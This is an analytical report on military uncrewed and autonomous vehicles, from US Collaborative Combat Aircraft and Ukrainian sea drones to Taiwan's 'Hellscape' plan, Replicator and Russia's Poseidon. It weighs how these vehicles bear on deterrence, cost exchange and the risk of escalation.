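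A General Atomics vice president has admitted that it is hard to use a tablet while flying a fighter and operating its weapons. In February 2026 the company replaced the tablet with a purpose-built interface and had the MQ-20 drone fly patrols and simulated attacks on the F-22 pilot's orders, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*.

The first test with an actual CCA prototype followed that October. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that an F-22 pilot gave high-level orders to a YFQ-44A, and software on the drone turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The pilot commanded only one drone. The idea is attractive because one pilot might command several, but that would put much more strain on the pilot's attention. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of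 'wingman' fighter drone* also lists electronic interference and lost communications among the conditions the Air Force still needs to examine.

### Who fires

In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert. According to Anduril's account, quoted in *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026), the aircraft's software received a target track (a running estimate of the target's position and heading), an operator ordered the attack, and the aircraft launched the missile. The YFQ-42A made its first shot with the same type of missile in November, from its internal weapons bay.

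Both US prototypes fired at digital targets. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) cites an Air Force spokesperson as saying that the July missile was inert. The shots therefore tested whether the drone could receive an order and release a missile safely, but not whether it could find and hit an enemy aircraft. Earlier, in December 2025, a Turkish Kizilelma drone fired at a physical target drone, and an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully engaged one with an AIM-120 missile.

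The Air Force says in its release on the July test, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, that CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release one. In the same release, General Dale White, who oversees the programme, says the tests confirm that CCA can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if the pilot picks a particular enemy aircraft and the software handles the steps between that order and the launch. That arrangement is human approval, and it matches Anduril's account of the test. But if the pilot's parameters were an area and a type of aircraft, the software would select the target, and the drone would be an autonomous weapon.

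The release also says that the operator will keep command of the aircraft "at all times", which requires a working link. Read strictly, this means a CCA must hold its fire if jamming cuts the link before anyone has approved an attack. An enemy could then use jamming alone to stop it from firing its missiles. That gives the Air Force a military reason to loosen the rule one day, even though its stated policy is clear.

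### How many, and at what price

In June 2026 the Air Force expected to buy more than 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by the end of the decade. By September it wanted at least 500 by 2032, a step up from its recent plans (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). Its long-term goal is about 1,000. The Air Force has not disclosed the value of its first production contracts or how many of each aircraft they cover.

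Price estimates have ranged from $5 million to $30 million per aircraft, with the upper figure about a third of the price of an F-35, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward 'Scale'*. For 2027 the Air Force asked Congress for $2.37 billion for the programme, including $996.5 million to buy aircraft and $1.37 billion for research and development. At $25 million each, the $996.5 million would buy about 40 aircraft, or fewer once spare parts are paid for. A fleet of 500 at that price would cost $12.5 billion before fuel, missiles, maintenance and software.

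The Air Force calls CCA "attritable", meaning cheap enough to risk in combat, though they are cheap only compared with crewed fighters. The US Army wants small attack drones for under $2,000 each, so one CCA at $25 million would cost as much as more than 12,500 of them. The Air Force could accept losing some CCA in a battle but could not use them up like ammunition.

### Small attack drones

Small attack drones in Ukraine usually leave far less to software. Most commonly, an operator picks the target and software handles only the terminal guidance, as in the Molniya, the cheap Russian drone described earlier.

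Terminal guidance became common because it solves a large problem with little computing. Suppose jamming cuts the link during the final approach in 60 percent of attacks. Pilots hit the target in 80 percent of attacks when the link holds and almost never when it fails, so about 32 percent of all attacks succeed. If terminal guidance hits 70 percent of the time after the link fails, the total rises to 74 percent. These numbers are invented, but a gain of that size would explain why an army might buy terminal guidance long before it trusts software to tell a tank from a tractor, since the operator has already made that judgment.

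Price matters too, because most of these drones do not last long. Inside Unmanned Systems cites reports from Ukraine that even reusable small drones average as few as 10 to 15 flights, although dedicated reconnaissance models have recently reached about 45. An expensive computer is hard to justify on a drone that will fly once. The US Army's Switchblade 600, an anti-tank loitering munition, costs about $170,000, roughly as much as 85 of the Army's $2,000 drones.

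### Boats

An armed uncrewed boat may travel for hours to reach a target, and software can handle most of that journey by holding a course between points on a map. The last part is harder because the target may turn, shoot back or hide behind a barrier, so operators generally steer the boat themselves, using its video. The Magura V5, which Ukraine has used in the Black Sea, works largely this way, with a satellite link to operators far from the coast.

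Newer boats have more software. In March 2026 a Ukrainian coastal defence brigade was testing the Barracuda, a boat that a photograph caption in DefenseScoop describes as having remote control, a modern tracking system and "artificial intelligence elements". That phrase could mean anything from steadying the camera to choosing which ships to attack, so it is poor evidence that the boat is an autonomous weapon.

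Boats are poor at searching because their cameras sit so low. The distance to the horizon in kilometres is about 3.57 times the square root of the camera's height in metres, ignoring the slight bending of light by the atmosphere. A camera 1.5 metres above the water has a horizon about 4.4 kilometres away, although it can see the upper parts of a tall ship beyond that. From an aircraft at 3,000 metres, the horizon is about 195 kilometres away. An attack boat therefore usually depends on aircraft, satellites or coastal radar to find a ship, and leaving the search to the boat's own software would not let its cameras see any farther.

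### Ground robots

Armies have mostly used ground robots to carry things. The US Army's Small Multi-Purpose Equipment Transport, or S-MET, follows infantry with supplies, recharges batteries and can evacuate casualties. The first version carries half a ton and the next is meant to carry a ton. If tests go well, the Army may order up to 2,195 of the newer vehicles in the 2027 financial year. The planned equipment includes drone launchers and mine-clearing gear, but S-MET is still mainly a transport vehicle rather than a combat vehicle.

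Ukraine has sent armed robots to the front, including the Droid TW 12.7, a small tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun. A unit of Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade says one Droid held a position for 45 days, with breaks for ammunition and maintenance. Soldiers operated it remotely and decided when it fired. If the claim is right, the robot was valuable because it kept people out of the trench, which required very little autonomy.

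### Why the ground is harder

An aircraft that stays above the terrain can fly straight for an hour without meeting anything, and a boat in open water can move almost as freely. Driving a ground vehicle requires deciding every few metres whether the grass ahead hides a ditch, whether the mud is firm enough to drive on and whether a bush can be pushed through. The vehicle's sensors are close to the ground, so a wall or a low rise blocks their view. Hills and buildings also block radio signals, so ground vehicles often have the worst link to their operators even though they need human help the most.

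Target selection is also harder on land than at sea. A street may contain one armoured vehicle among many cars, tractors, ambulances and people, and most alarms are false when targets are that rare. Far out at sea, radar can track the few ships in a war zone against a fairly plain background.

Open water and airspace make the software's job easier only when there is little traffic. A strait full of fishing boats and tankers could be as confusing as a road, and an airliner may cross an area where drones are hunting military aircraft. Waves and spray also obstruct a boat's camera. Ground vehicles have one advantage, which is that they can stop and wait for instructions when they do not recognise what is in front of them, while an aircraft has to keep flying and will eventually run out of fuel.

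### How a swarm shares its tasks

A swarm is a group of vehicles that coordinate with one another, so a person can direct the group instead of steering each member. Each drone can hold formation by following simple rules, such as keeping a minimum distance from its neighbours and matching their speed. Dividing up targets or search areas is harder, because the drones need some way to arrive at a shared plan.

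A common method of dividing tasks among drones works like an auction. Each drone estimates the effort each task would take, perhaps as flying time, and sends its estimates to the others as bids. Suppose drone A needs 2 minutes to reach a radar and 3 to reach a missile launcher, while drone B needs 3 and 8. If each chose its nearest target, both would attack the radar. If the lowest bid is accepted first, A gets the radar and B gets the launcher, for a total of 10 minutes. Sending A to the launcher and B to the radar takes only 6. Better algorithms find such solutions by comparing whole combinations of assignments, but they need more messages or a central computer that receives every bid.

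Jamming weakens both methods. If A loses contact, B may assume A has crashed and attack A's target. A central computer can keep the plan consistent, but the swarm loses its coordinator if an enemy destroys that computer or cuts its link. Planners can avoid some of these problems by assigning each drone its own area before launch. This needs no communication, but it adapts badly when most targets turn out to be in one place.

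A swarm that divides tasks among its drones is not necessarily an autonomous weapon. If a person approves ten particular vehicles and the drones work out which drone attacks which vehicle, the person has still selected every target. This is no longer true if the drones are allowed to add vehicles they discover on the way.

Swarms used in combat seem to be small. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* described Ukrainian soldiers attacking a trench with one reconnaissance drone and two bomber drones that ran software from the company Swarmer. The soldiers set the target area, the reconnaissance drone planned the route, and the two bombers coordinated when each would strike. The V2U may also coordinate in groups, though the evidence is partly based on wing markings. The US Army has tried swarms in exercises, but *Inside Unmanned Systems* found no specialised swarming drone in the Army's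 plans.

### Chinese vehicles on parade and in service

China displayed large stealth drones, drones resembling CCA, uncrewed submarines and four-legged robots at its military parade in Beijing in September 2025. Inside Unmanned Systems' *CCA Moves Force Multiplication & Affordable Mass Closer to Reality* takes the parade as a sign that China is building up squadrons that combine fighters and drones. This may be right, but a parade is weak evidence because a drone on a lorry might be a working aircraft, an early prototype or a model, and spectators cannot see its software.

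There is better evidence for the GJ-2, an armed drone that the Chinese air force has operated for years. Its export version, the Wing Loong II, was used in combat in Libya. Operators fly the GJ-2 remotely and choose its targets, so it is closer to an American Reaper than to a CCA. The GJ-11, a stealthy flying wing, is somewhere between public display and established service. In November 2025, the Chinese air force released a video of one flying with crewed J-20 and J-16D aircraft. The video is evidence that the GJ-11 can fly alongside fighters, but it doesn't show whether a pilot in one of them was giving it orders or how much its software decides.

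The table compares the main examples. "Combat use" refers to the vehicle itself, which may have fought without using all of its autonomous functions.

| Vehicle | Left to software | Human role | Evidence of combat use |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQ-42A and FQ-44A (US) | Flying, manoeuvres, steps of the firing sequence | Assigns tasks, authorises each weapon release | None; tests against digital targets |
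| Molniya with terminal guidance (Russia) | Final approach | Flies, searches, selects target | Strong; mass use in Ukraine |
| V2U without modem (Russia) | Navigation, search, target selection, attack | Plans mission and launches | Strong for use; good for target selection |
| Magura V5 (Ukraine) | Parts of the route | Steers the attack, selects target | Strong; Black Sea |
| Droid TW 12.7 (Ukraine) | Little | Drives, decides when to fire | Reported by the unit that used it |
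| GJ-2 / Wing Loong II (China) | Routine flying | Flies remotely, selects target, fires | Strong for the export version, in Libya |
| GJ-11 (China) | Flying; the rest is unclear | Unclear | None known |

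## How autonomous forces are meant to deter an attack

Autonomous forces deter an attack only if a rival government concludes that attacking would now go worse for it. Supporters think large numbers of cheap vehicles can lead a rival to that conclusion, mainly through deterrence by denial. They expect the vehicles to survive the opening strikes, spare the defender's crews and keep working under jamming, which should lower an attacker's chance of success and increase its losses.

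### The attacker's sum

Without retaliation, the earlier sum for an attacker's decision reduces to the chance of success p times the prize V, minus the cost of the fighting C. If S is the value of staying at peace, attacking pays when

pV − C > S.

If the prize is again worth 100 and peace is worth 0, an attack with a 60 percent chance of success and losses of 40 is worth 60 − 40 = 20, which is better than peace. A drone force that cuts the chance of success to 40 percent and raises the losses to 50 reduces the attack's value to 40 − 50 = −10, as in the earlier example.

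The result depends heavily on how much the attacker values the prize. If V were 300, the same drone force would still leave an expected gain of 120 − 50 = 70, and somewhat heavier losses would do little to deter such a government. If losses stayed at 50, the defender would have to push the attacker's chance of success below 50/300, or about 17 percent.

Drones also do little to change what peace is worth. China claims Taiwan, a self-governing island across a strait about 170 kilometres wide, and has not ruled out taking it by force. According to Brookings' *Six takeaways from Commander of US Indo-Pacific Command Admiral Samuel Paparo*, Paparo has said that China might fight what it saw as a "war of necessity" if Taiwan declared independence, or if Beijing decided it could never gain the island by other means. In the model, S would then be negative. If Beijing put it at −15, an attack worth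 −10 would look better.

### Survival, crews and jamming

A strong attacker will try to destroy the defender's weapons before they can be used, which is easier when the defender has only a few expensive ones. *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026) notes that Taiwan moved in 2019 to buy 66 F-16V fighters for $8.1 billion. That is about $123 million each, and the fighters need airfields, whose locations China knows. At an assumed price of $100,000 each, the same money would buy 81,000 drones. If each Chinese missile destroyed a lorry carrying 20 drones, 1,000 missiles would still leave 61,000.

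The comparison slightly overstates the drones' advantage, because they also need storage, fuel and launch crews. In peacetime, fighters can also meet the Chinese aircraft that regularly fly near the island, which attack drones cannot do. But in a war that opens with thousands of missiles, a force spread over hundreds of hiding places should keep more of its strength, so the attacker cannot count on a first strike to raise p.

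Uncrewed vehicles also spare the people who would otherwise be on board. After an American F-15E went down over Iran on April 2, 2026, the United States used 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel to rescue its crew of two, according to CSIS. A downed drone has no crew to rescue. A defender who loses fewer people can keep fighting longer, which should discourage an attacker who hopes casualties will make the defender give up.

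But a country may not show much resolve by deploying a force it can lose with little harm to itself. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that the small American garrison in West Berlin could deter the Soviet Union even though it could not stop the Soviet army, because its troops would die in an attack and the United States could hardly ignore their deaths. A rival could sink a hundred uncrewed boats and bet that nobody would go to war over them. The political scientist Amy Zegart has argued, however, that threats that are cheap to carry out can be more believable because a country can keep them up for years.

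Whether using drones suggests a weak commitment depends largely on who uses them. Taiwan's people live on the island they would be defending, so their use of drones does not suggest that they have little at stake. That inference is more reasonable for the United States, which could send drones across an ocean and then decide to go no further. A US drone that sank a landing ship would still weaken the invasion, whatever it signalled, but the attacker might doubt that the United States would do anything more.

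Jamming is the cheapest way to defeat a large drone force, and autonomy matters to deterrence mostly because it removes that option. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. One Ukrainian company sells guidance modules for $300. If a basic drone costs $700 and 15 percent arrive, each arrival costs about $4,700. If adding the module raises the share that arrive to 75 percent, each arrival costs about $1,300. The paper adds that these strikes remain imprecise, so each hit would cost more than each arrival in both cases.

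### What a favourable cost exchange can do

The cost exchange compares what one side spends on an attack with what the other side spends to stop it or loses to it. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025) describes the aim as making an adversary use a countermeasure, such as an interceptor missile, that costs much more than the drone it targets.

Suppose an island's defenders launch 100 drones, each costing $50,000, at an invasion fleet. The fleet fires one $1 million interceptor at each drone and stops 90 of them, and the other ten do $5 million of damage each. The attack costs the fleet $150 million, $100 million in interceptors and $50 million in damage, which is 30 times the $5 million the defenders spent on drones. Cheaper defences could erase most of that advantage. If the fleet used guns and small interceptor drones that cost $10,000 a shot and stopped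 99 of the 100 drones, its total cost would fall to $6 million.

Even a very good ratio may not deter anyone. Spending $1 million to protect a billion-dollar ship with hundreds of people aboard is sensible, and a country as rich as China could afford to do it many times. The number of interceptors a ship carries is a stricter limit. A ship with 60 interceptors that fires two at each incoming weapon can deal with 30 weapons. After that it has to rely on guns and jamming, or leave. Cheap drones probably do more for deterrence by using up a ship's interceptors, which lowers p, than by making its defense expensive, which only raises C.

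### Hellscape in the Taiwan Strait

Paparo made the best-known plan of this kind public in June 2024, when he spoke of turning the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape". The Washington Times (2024) reports that he thinks China wants a short war that it can win before other countries react. Thousands of drones, uncrewed boats and uncrewed submarines would attack the invasion fleet as it crossed. He said they would make the invaders miserable for a month, and that this would buy time for "the rest of everything", in a remark quoted by Greggo, in *Does the Hellscape strategy undermine U.S. strategic ambiguity regarding Taiwan?*

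Greggo calls the plan a shaky attempt at deterrence. One difficulty is that the United States has long declined to say whether it would fight for Taiwan. An American drone barrage can deter China only if China's leaders think an American president would order it, and a plainer promise to do so would make US policy less ambiguous.

Distance is another difficulty. Paparo himself has said that a small drone with an hour's endurance is inadequate for an ocean 8,000 miles across. Drones launched from distant bases need more range, so they cost more and there are fewer of them. Pettyjohn and Campbell therefore redesign Hellscape as a plan for Taiwan's forces, which can launch from the island. Their version is also more ambitious because it is meant to stop a landing without American help.

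They divide the approach to the island into four layers. In the outer layer, 80 to 40 kilometres offshore, long-range attack drones, uncrewed boats, underwater drones and anti-ship missiles hit the fleet from several directions. Between 40 and 5 kilometres, sea mines slow the landing craft and force them into narrow channels, where attack drones can find them. Short-range drones take over for the last 5 kilometres and on the beaches. The attacks become denser as the troops get closer.

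The outer layer would depend on autonomous weapons. China would probably open the war by jamming navigation and attacking Taiwan's satellites and networks, so Pettyjohn and Campbell assume nobody on the island could track individual ships. Commanders would need only the fleet's rough location and heading. Each weapon would search an assigned area with its own sensors and attack any ship it found. An underwater drone might let several ships pass before detonating, to improve its chance of hitting a valuable one.

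Drones that attack any ship would waste weapons on decoys, because China could fill the strait with militia boats carrying radar reflectors and false heat sources. Pettyjohn and Campbell accept the waste in return for a force that still works after losing contact with its headquarters. For deterrence that seems a reasonable trade, because an attacker can no longer hope to win by cutting the force's communications. China also plans to carry troops and supplies on civilian ships, which creates legal problems that an "attack any ship" rule makes worse.

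Drones help the defender most if they disable ships early, because the Chinese navy would have to make repeated crossings to land its force. By one estimate, it can land 19,000 troops in a single trip, while the Allies landed more than 156,000 on the first day in Normandy. If a ship carries 500 troops and has to make six crossings, disabling it before the first landing keeps 3,000 troops off the island, while disabling it before the last keeps off only 500. Drones can take a ship out of the landing without sinking it, for example by wrecking its radar so that it needs a week of repairs.

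Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that a salvo of 100 attack drones and 50 Harpoon cruise missiles would damage about ten ships. The drones alone would hit two or three. Taiwan recently bought 400 Harpoons, according to the Modern War Institute. That is enough for eight such salvos, which would damage perhaps 80 ships if every launcher survived. Damaging 80 ships with drones alone would take roughly 2,700 to 4,000 drones, if later salvos did as well as the first. China has more than 140 major warships, besides its landing ships and civilian vessels.

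Those figures are more favorable to the plan than they first appear, since Pettyjohn and Campbell want Taiwan to have tens of thousands of drones. But the two researchers calculated the figures themselves, and a fleet would adapt after the first salvo. The estimate also makes Hellscape look less like a cheap replacement for missiles, because most of the damage in the mixed salvo depends on having both drones and missiles.

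### When the attacker has drones too

China can build the same weapons in larger numbers. Wang reported in the South China Morning Post in 2024 that Chinese military observers expected their forces to respond to American drones with bigger swarms. According to the Taipei Times (2026), Paparo told US senators in April 2026 that China wanted its drones to lead an assault, but he argued that large numbers of cheap, expendable weapons still favour the defender.

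There is good reason to think he is right about a landing, because troopships have to cross open water on a predictable course while the defender's launchers can hide among buildings and hills. The invader still has to send people, since drones can sink ships but cannot occupy a city. In Ukraine, drones over the front have inflicted heavy losses on attackers.

The advantage may not hold before the landing or after it. Chinese drones could spend weeks hunting launchers and using up Taiwan's air-defence missiles before any troops sailed. In the earlier example, Taiwan's drones cut p to 0.4 and raised C to 50. If China's own drones brought those figures back to 0.5 and 45, an attack would again have a positive value, of 5. An invader that seized ground quickly could also use the same cheap weapons to help hold it.

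A landing is only one kind of attack. Pettyjohn and Campbell concede that Taiwan could not stop a missile bombardment, and drones that sink ships near the beaches would do less against a blockade enforced from farther out. Paparo thinks a blockade would also be difficult for China. But making an invasion less attractive could make a bombardment or blockade look better by comparison, so a defender has to estimate the value of each option to the attacker.

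In a Modern War Institute essay responding to Pettyjohn and Campbell, Wes Hutto calls their idea "creative and brilliant" as a way to fight but doubts that Taiwan will ever adopt it. He counts fewer than 50 larger drones in Taiwan's arsenal, including long-range attack drones, compared with several hundred fighters. In his view, governments buy fighters and warships partly to look like sovereign states, which matters a great deal to Taiwan because few other states recognise it. Taiwan's two main parties also disagree on whether China is a threat. He points out that successful denial in Ukraine has meant more than four years of war, a prospect that voters are hard to persuade to accept.

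Hutto concludes that deterrence would still depend on an American commitment. He mostly addresses whether Taiwan will build the drone force, and leaves open what China would do if it existed. He is persuasive on the first question. Beijing can count Taiwan's purchases, so a published plan for tens of thousands of drones will not lower its estimate of p much while Taiwan owns so few.

### Replicator and the problem of showing a hidden force

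The United States had similar trouble with its own purchases. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a programme to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous vehicles within 18 to 24 months. She wanted to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The first phase had a budget of about $1 billion over two years.

Hicks and Sherman explain in *Move Fast and Scale*, their insiders' history of the programme, that the Pentagon publicised the aim and timetable but kept most details secret. They thought the announcement would help deter China, but that publishing the details would help Chinese engineers and planners. The Pentagon confirmed only a few of the models it was buying.

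Chinese state television ran a segment within days, with a hologram of Hicks in the studio, and a half-hour broadcast a year later. Chinese commentary called the goal "wishful thinking" and "a fantasy". Hicks and Sherman take the coverage as a sign that their words had unsettled China, but it is weak evidence either way. State media may mock a programme that worries the army, and the coverage does not show that China thinks an attack is less likely to succeed.

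The dilemma is worse for autonomous vehicles than for most weapons because rivals cannot see what the software can do until the owner demonstrates it. A navy can publicly show a missile hitting an old ship without revealing much about how to stop the next one. Letting foreign observers see the results of a target-recognition test, but not the data behind them, would help somewhat. A combat record would also help, although a rival can always wonder whether the next software update will perform as well.

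Secrecy can also hide a shortfall. By its August 2025 deadline, Replicator had delivered only hundreds of vehicles. Hicks and Sherman say it was on schedule when they left office that January and they do not know what happened afterwards. They cite a former official who said that by June 2025 hundreds had arrived and thousands more were on contract. Both have a stake in the programme's reputation, but their account agrees with others. Responsible Statecraft contrasts the figure with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's testimony that June, in which he spoke of "enormous strides" towards thousands. Deliveries may have reached the thousands since, but the Pentagon has published no count to confirm it.

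Most of the vehicles delivered by the deadline were Switchblades, according to Steckler, who interviewed two officials involved. These loitering munitions cost about $100,000 each even by the lower estimates, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost under $1,000. The officials blamed procedure. Replicator had no budget line, so it had to use the armed services' money and existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and two separate offices managed the Switchblade, one for the airframe and one for the warhead. Congress made things harder by passing the 2024 defence budget six months late and passing no regular defence budget for 2025.

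The choice of weapon matters as much as the number. A Switchblade has a range of tens of kilometres, so it could defend Taiwan only if it were already on the island or on a vessel in the strait. A thousand of them stored in California would do little to deter China from attacking.

### Production and Chinese parts

A drone force uses up its stock very quickly. Steckler reports that Ukraine deploys roughly 9,000 drones a day. At that rate, a stock of 50,000 would last less than six days, and the month Paparo describes would take 270,000. Most of Ukraine's drones are small and short-ranged, and a battle against a fleet would need fewer, larger ones. But Taiwan would find it much harder than Ukraine to bring in more, because it is an island and the enemy's navy would surround it.

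Chinese companies hold about 90 percent of the US commercial drone market and more than 80 percent of the world market, and the United States relies on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. Many drones on the Pentagon's approved list still contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers. Beijing could stop selling these parts in a crisis, before any fighting began. If it knows that the other side cannot replace its losses, it may also expect to win by outlasting the first few weeks.

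Avoiding Chinese parts is possible but expensive. One manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive" because of the rules against Chinese parts. That sounds like an extreme case, though wages explain part of a large gap. A worker at one Ukrainian manufacturer earns about $500 a month, while a comparable American earns more than $5,000. Taiwan has the same problem, and Pettyjohn and Campbell say the cost of non-Chinese supply chains is a main constraint on its drone industry. Raising the price of each drone weakens the cost exchange.

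One hopeful sign is LUCAS, an attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. SpektreWorks, a small American company, won a $30 million contract for it in the summer of 2025, and US forces were flying it in combat less than a year later. Nobody outside the company seems to know how many drones it could build in a war. The safest course for deterrence is to stockpile them, but drones go out of date quickly because software and radios that work against this year's jamming may fail against next year's. A government therefore has to keep paying to update its stockpile.

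### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is responding to Replicator's scattered management with a new headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on September 30, 2026. A four-star officer would lead the command, which would build and supply autonomous vehicles for all the services, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A Senate committee had proposed a similar command in June in its draft of the annual defence bill (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*).

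A team called Project Agincourt has a year to set up the Autonomous Warfare Command. Hegseth named the team after the 1415 battle in which English longbows beat a larger French army in armour. He says the lesson of Ukraine is to build an organisation that can adapt rather than bet on one type of drone, and he wants the same organisation to handle both buying and fighting, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. That would address a weakness of Replicator, which sent units new drones without any new doctrine for using them.

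*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that requires the Pentagon to send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and the command to begin initial operations by October 1. The command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange". Creating a new combatant command requires legislation, but the memo says the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

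Funding and congressional support for the new autonomous command are both uncertain. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up funds are supposed to come from a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority, and that its passage was in doubt by October. By December the bill seemed to have stalled and House support for the command looked weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The Pentagon has also asked for roughly $54 billion in 2027 for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over from Replicator and began with $225 million. The size of that request shows serious intent, but it will affect China's estimates mainly if Congress grants the money and the vehicles arrive.

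### Ukraine's sea drones in the Black Sea

The war in the Black Sea provides the strongest evidence that cheap uncrewed vehicles can deny an area to a much larger force. Ukraine had almost no navy left when it sent drone boats and aerial drones against the Russian base at Sevastopol in October 2022. In February and March 2024, its Magura V5 boats sank the missile corvette Ivanovets, the landing ship Tsezar Kunikov and the patrol ship Sergei Kotov. By then Russia had moved many of its ships east to Novorossiysk, and Ukraine was exporting grain from Odesa again, even though Russia had withdrawn in July 2023 from the agreement protecting the shipments.

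The boats did not achieve this alone. Pettyjohn and Campbell write that the boats have sunk large Russian warships, but the largest of those three, the Tsezar Kunikov, displaced about 4,000 tonnes. The cruiser Moskva, about three times that size, sank in April 2022 after Ukrainian anti-ship missiles hit it. Cruise missiles later struck ships in dock at Sevastopol. The campaign also provides little evidence about target-selection software, because people steered most of the boats in their final attacks.

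Geography helped Ukraine as well. In 2022, Turkey closed the straits into the Black Sea to Russian and Ukrainian warships, except those returning to their bases, so Russia could not easily bring in replacements from its other fleets. China would be fighting next to its own shipyards and could send more ships.

More importantly for deterrence, Ukraine had no fleet of drone boats to show Russia before the invasion of February 2022, so the campaign counts as neither a success nor a failure at preventing war. It does show that the capability behind a threat of denial can be real, which should raise other governments' estimates of C and lower their estimates of p.

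The boats did have a smaller deterrent effect. Russian commanders stopped sending surface ships into the western Black Sea because they expected to lose them. But Russia kept firing missiles and drones at Odesa's port and kept fighting on land. Deterring one kind of attack shifted the effort to others, much as a stronger defence of Taiwan's beaches might make a blockade more attractive.

### Poseidon and the threat of punishment

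Russia's Poseidon is an uncrewed vehicle meant for deterrence by punishment. It is a very large nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, and a submarine carries it to sea. President Vladimir Putin presented it in March 2018 and announced in October 2025 that Russia had launched one from a submarine and started its reactor. Reported warhead yields range from about 2 to 100 megatons, and most analysts doubt the higher figure.

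Poseidon is a Russian torpedo meant to cross an ocean at great depth and destroy a port or coastal city. Russia argues that American missile defences might one day stop enough Russian missiles to make retaliation uncertain, but could not stop a torpedo. In the fuller version of the attacker's sum, which subtracts qH for retaliation, Poseidon is meant to keep q, the probability of retaliation, high. It does not defend territory or affect whether an invasion succeeds.

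The torpedo needs autonomy because radio waves hardly penetrate seawater. At 100 kilometres an hour, a 10,000-kilometre journey would take more than four days, and for most of that time nobody could steer the torpedo or reliably call it back. It would have to navigate, avoid obstacles and perhaps evade pursuers by itself. Yet it is probably not an autonomous weapon under the definitions used here, because if a person has chosen a particular harbour before launch, the software only has to get the torpedo there.

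Poseidon probably adds little to Russia's ability to punish. Russia already has hundreds of long-range missiles on land and in submarines, far more than existing American defences could stop, so q was already high. Because Poseidon would take days to arrive, it is a poor choice for a surprise attack and makes sense mainly as revenge. It may be more useful for frightening the public and as insurance against future defences.

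Credibility is the larger problem. A threat to destroy a coastal city is believable as a response to a nuclear attack on Russia, but much less believable as a response to anything smaller. Russia's nuclear weapons did not stop Ukraine from sinking Russian warships and burning Russian refineries with drones.

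## How autonomous forces could start or widen a war

The attacker's calculation assumes that a government chooses war after comparing it with peace. Armed uncrewed vehicles could affect that choice, but they could also start fighting that nobody chose. Leaders may use force more readily when they have no crew to lose. Weapons may act so fast that diplomats have no time to intervene. Two automated forces may react to each other in ways that neither side has tested, and a government may mistake a malfunction in a rival's weapon for a deliberate attack. Any of these could start a war or cause escalation (a rise in intensity or scope) in one already under way.

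### More confrontations when no crew is at risk

A government that sends a crewed aircraft into disputed airspace risks the crew being killed or imprisoned. If it sends a drone, it will probably lose only a machine. Voters seem to care about the difference. Several studies, including the survey experiments in Walsh and Schulzke's *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), have found Americans more willing to support missions by drones than by crewed aircraft.

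Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, worry more about the combination of low casualties, low prices and swarming. They accept that countries don't necessarily use cheap weapons more often. But a large swarm attacking from many directions is hard to stop, so a government that can lose the swarm without losing people has a strong reason to strike first. Swarms might also damage the antennas and command posts that control a rival's nuclear weapons. Even a government that doubted such an attack would work might become more nervous once it was possible.

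In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg agrees that drones make confrontations more frequent, but argues that each one is less likely to grow into a larger war. Whether the total risk of war rises or falls depends on the size of the two effects, and nobody has good estimates of either. As a hypothetical example, if drones led to five times as many confrontations and made each a third as likely to end in war, the total risk would rise by about two-thirds. If they only doubled the number of confrontations and made each a quarter as likely to end in war, the risk would halve.

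### How players responded to the loss of a drone

The best evidence that drones reduce escalation comes from the wargames in Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia shoots down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring American ally. Four teams learned that they had lost an MQ-1 Predator drone, and the other three that they had lost a crewed MC-12 and all four people on board. Each team had 30 minutes to advise a senior commander on how to respond.

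All three teams that lost an aircraft with its crew recommended military strikes, while none of the four that lost a drone did. If the same three teams would have recommended strikes whatever they had lost, the chance of all three being in the crewed-aircraft group was 1 in 35.

The teams that lost a drone proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and a show of force, because they feared that doing nothing would invite more attacks. But they also joked about the loss, and one officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." The teams that lost a crew talked about the dead and about American resolve. An MC-12 costs about $17 million and a Predator about $4 million, but none of those teams mentioned money, so the price difference probably does not explain the result.

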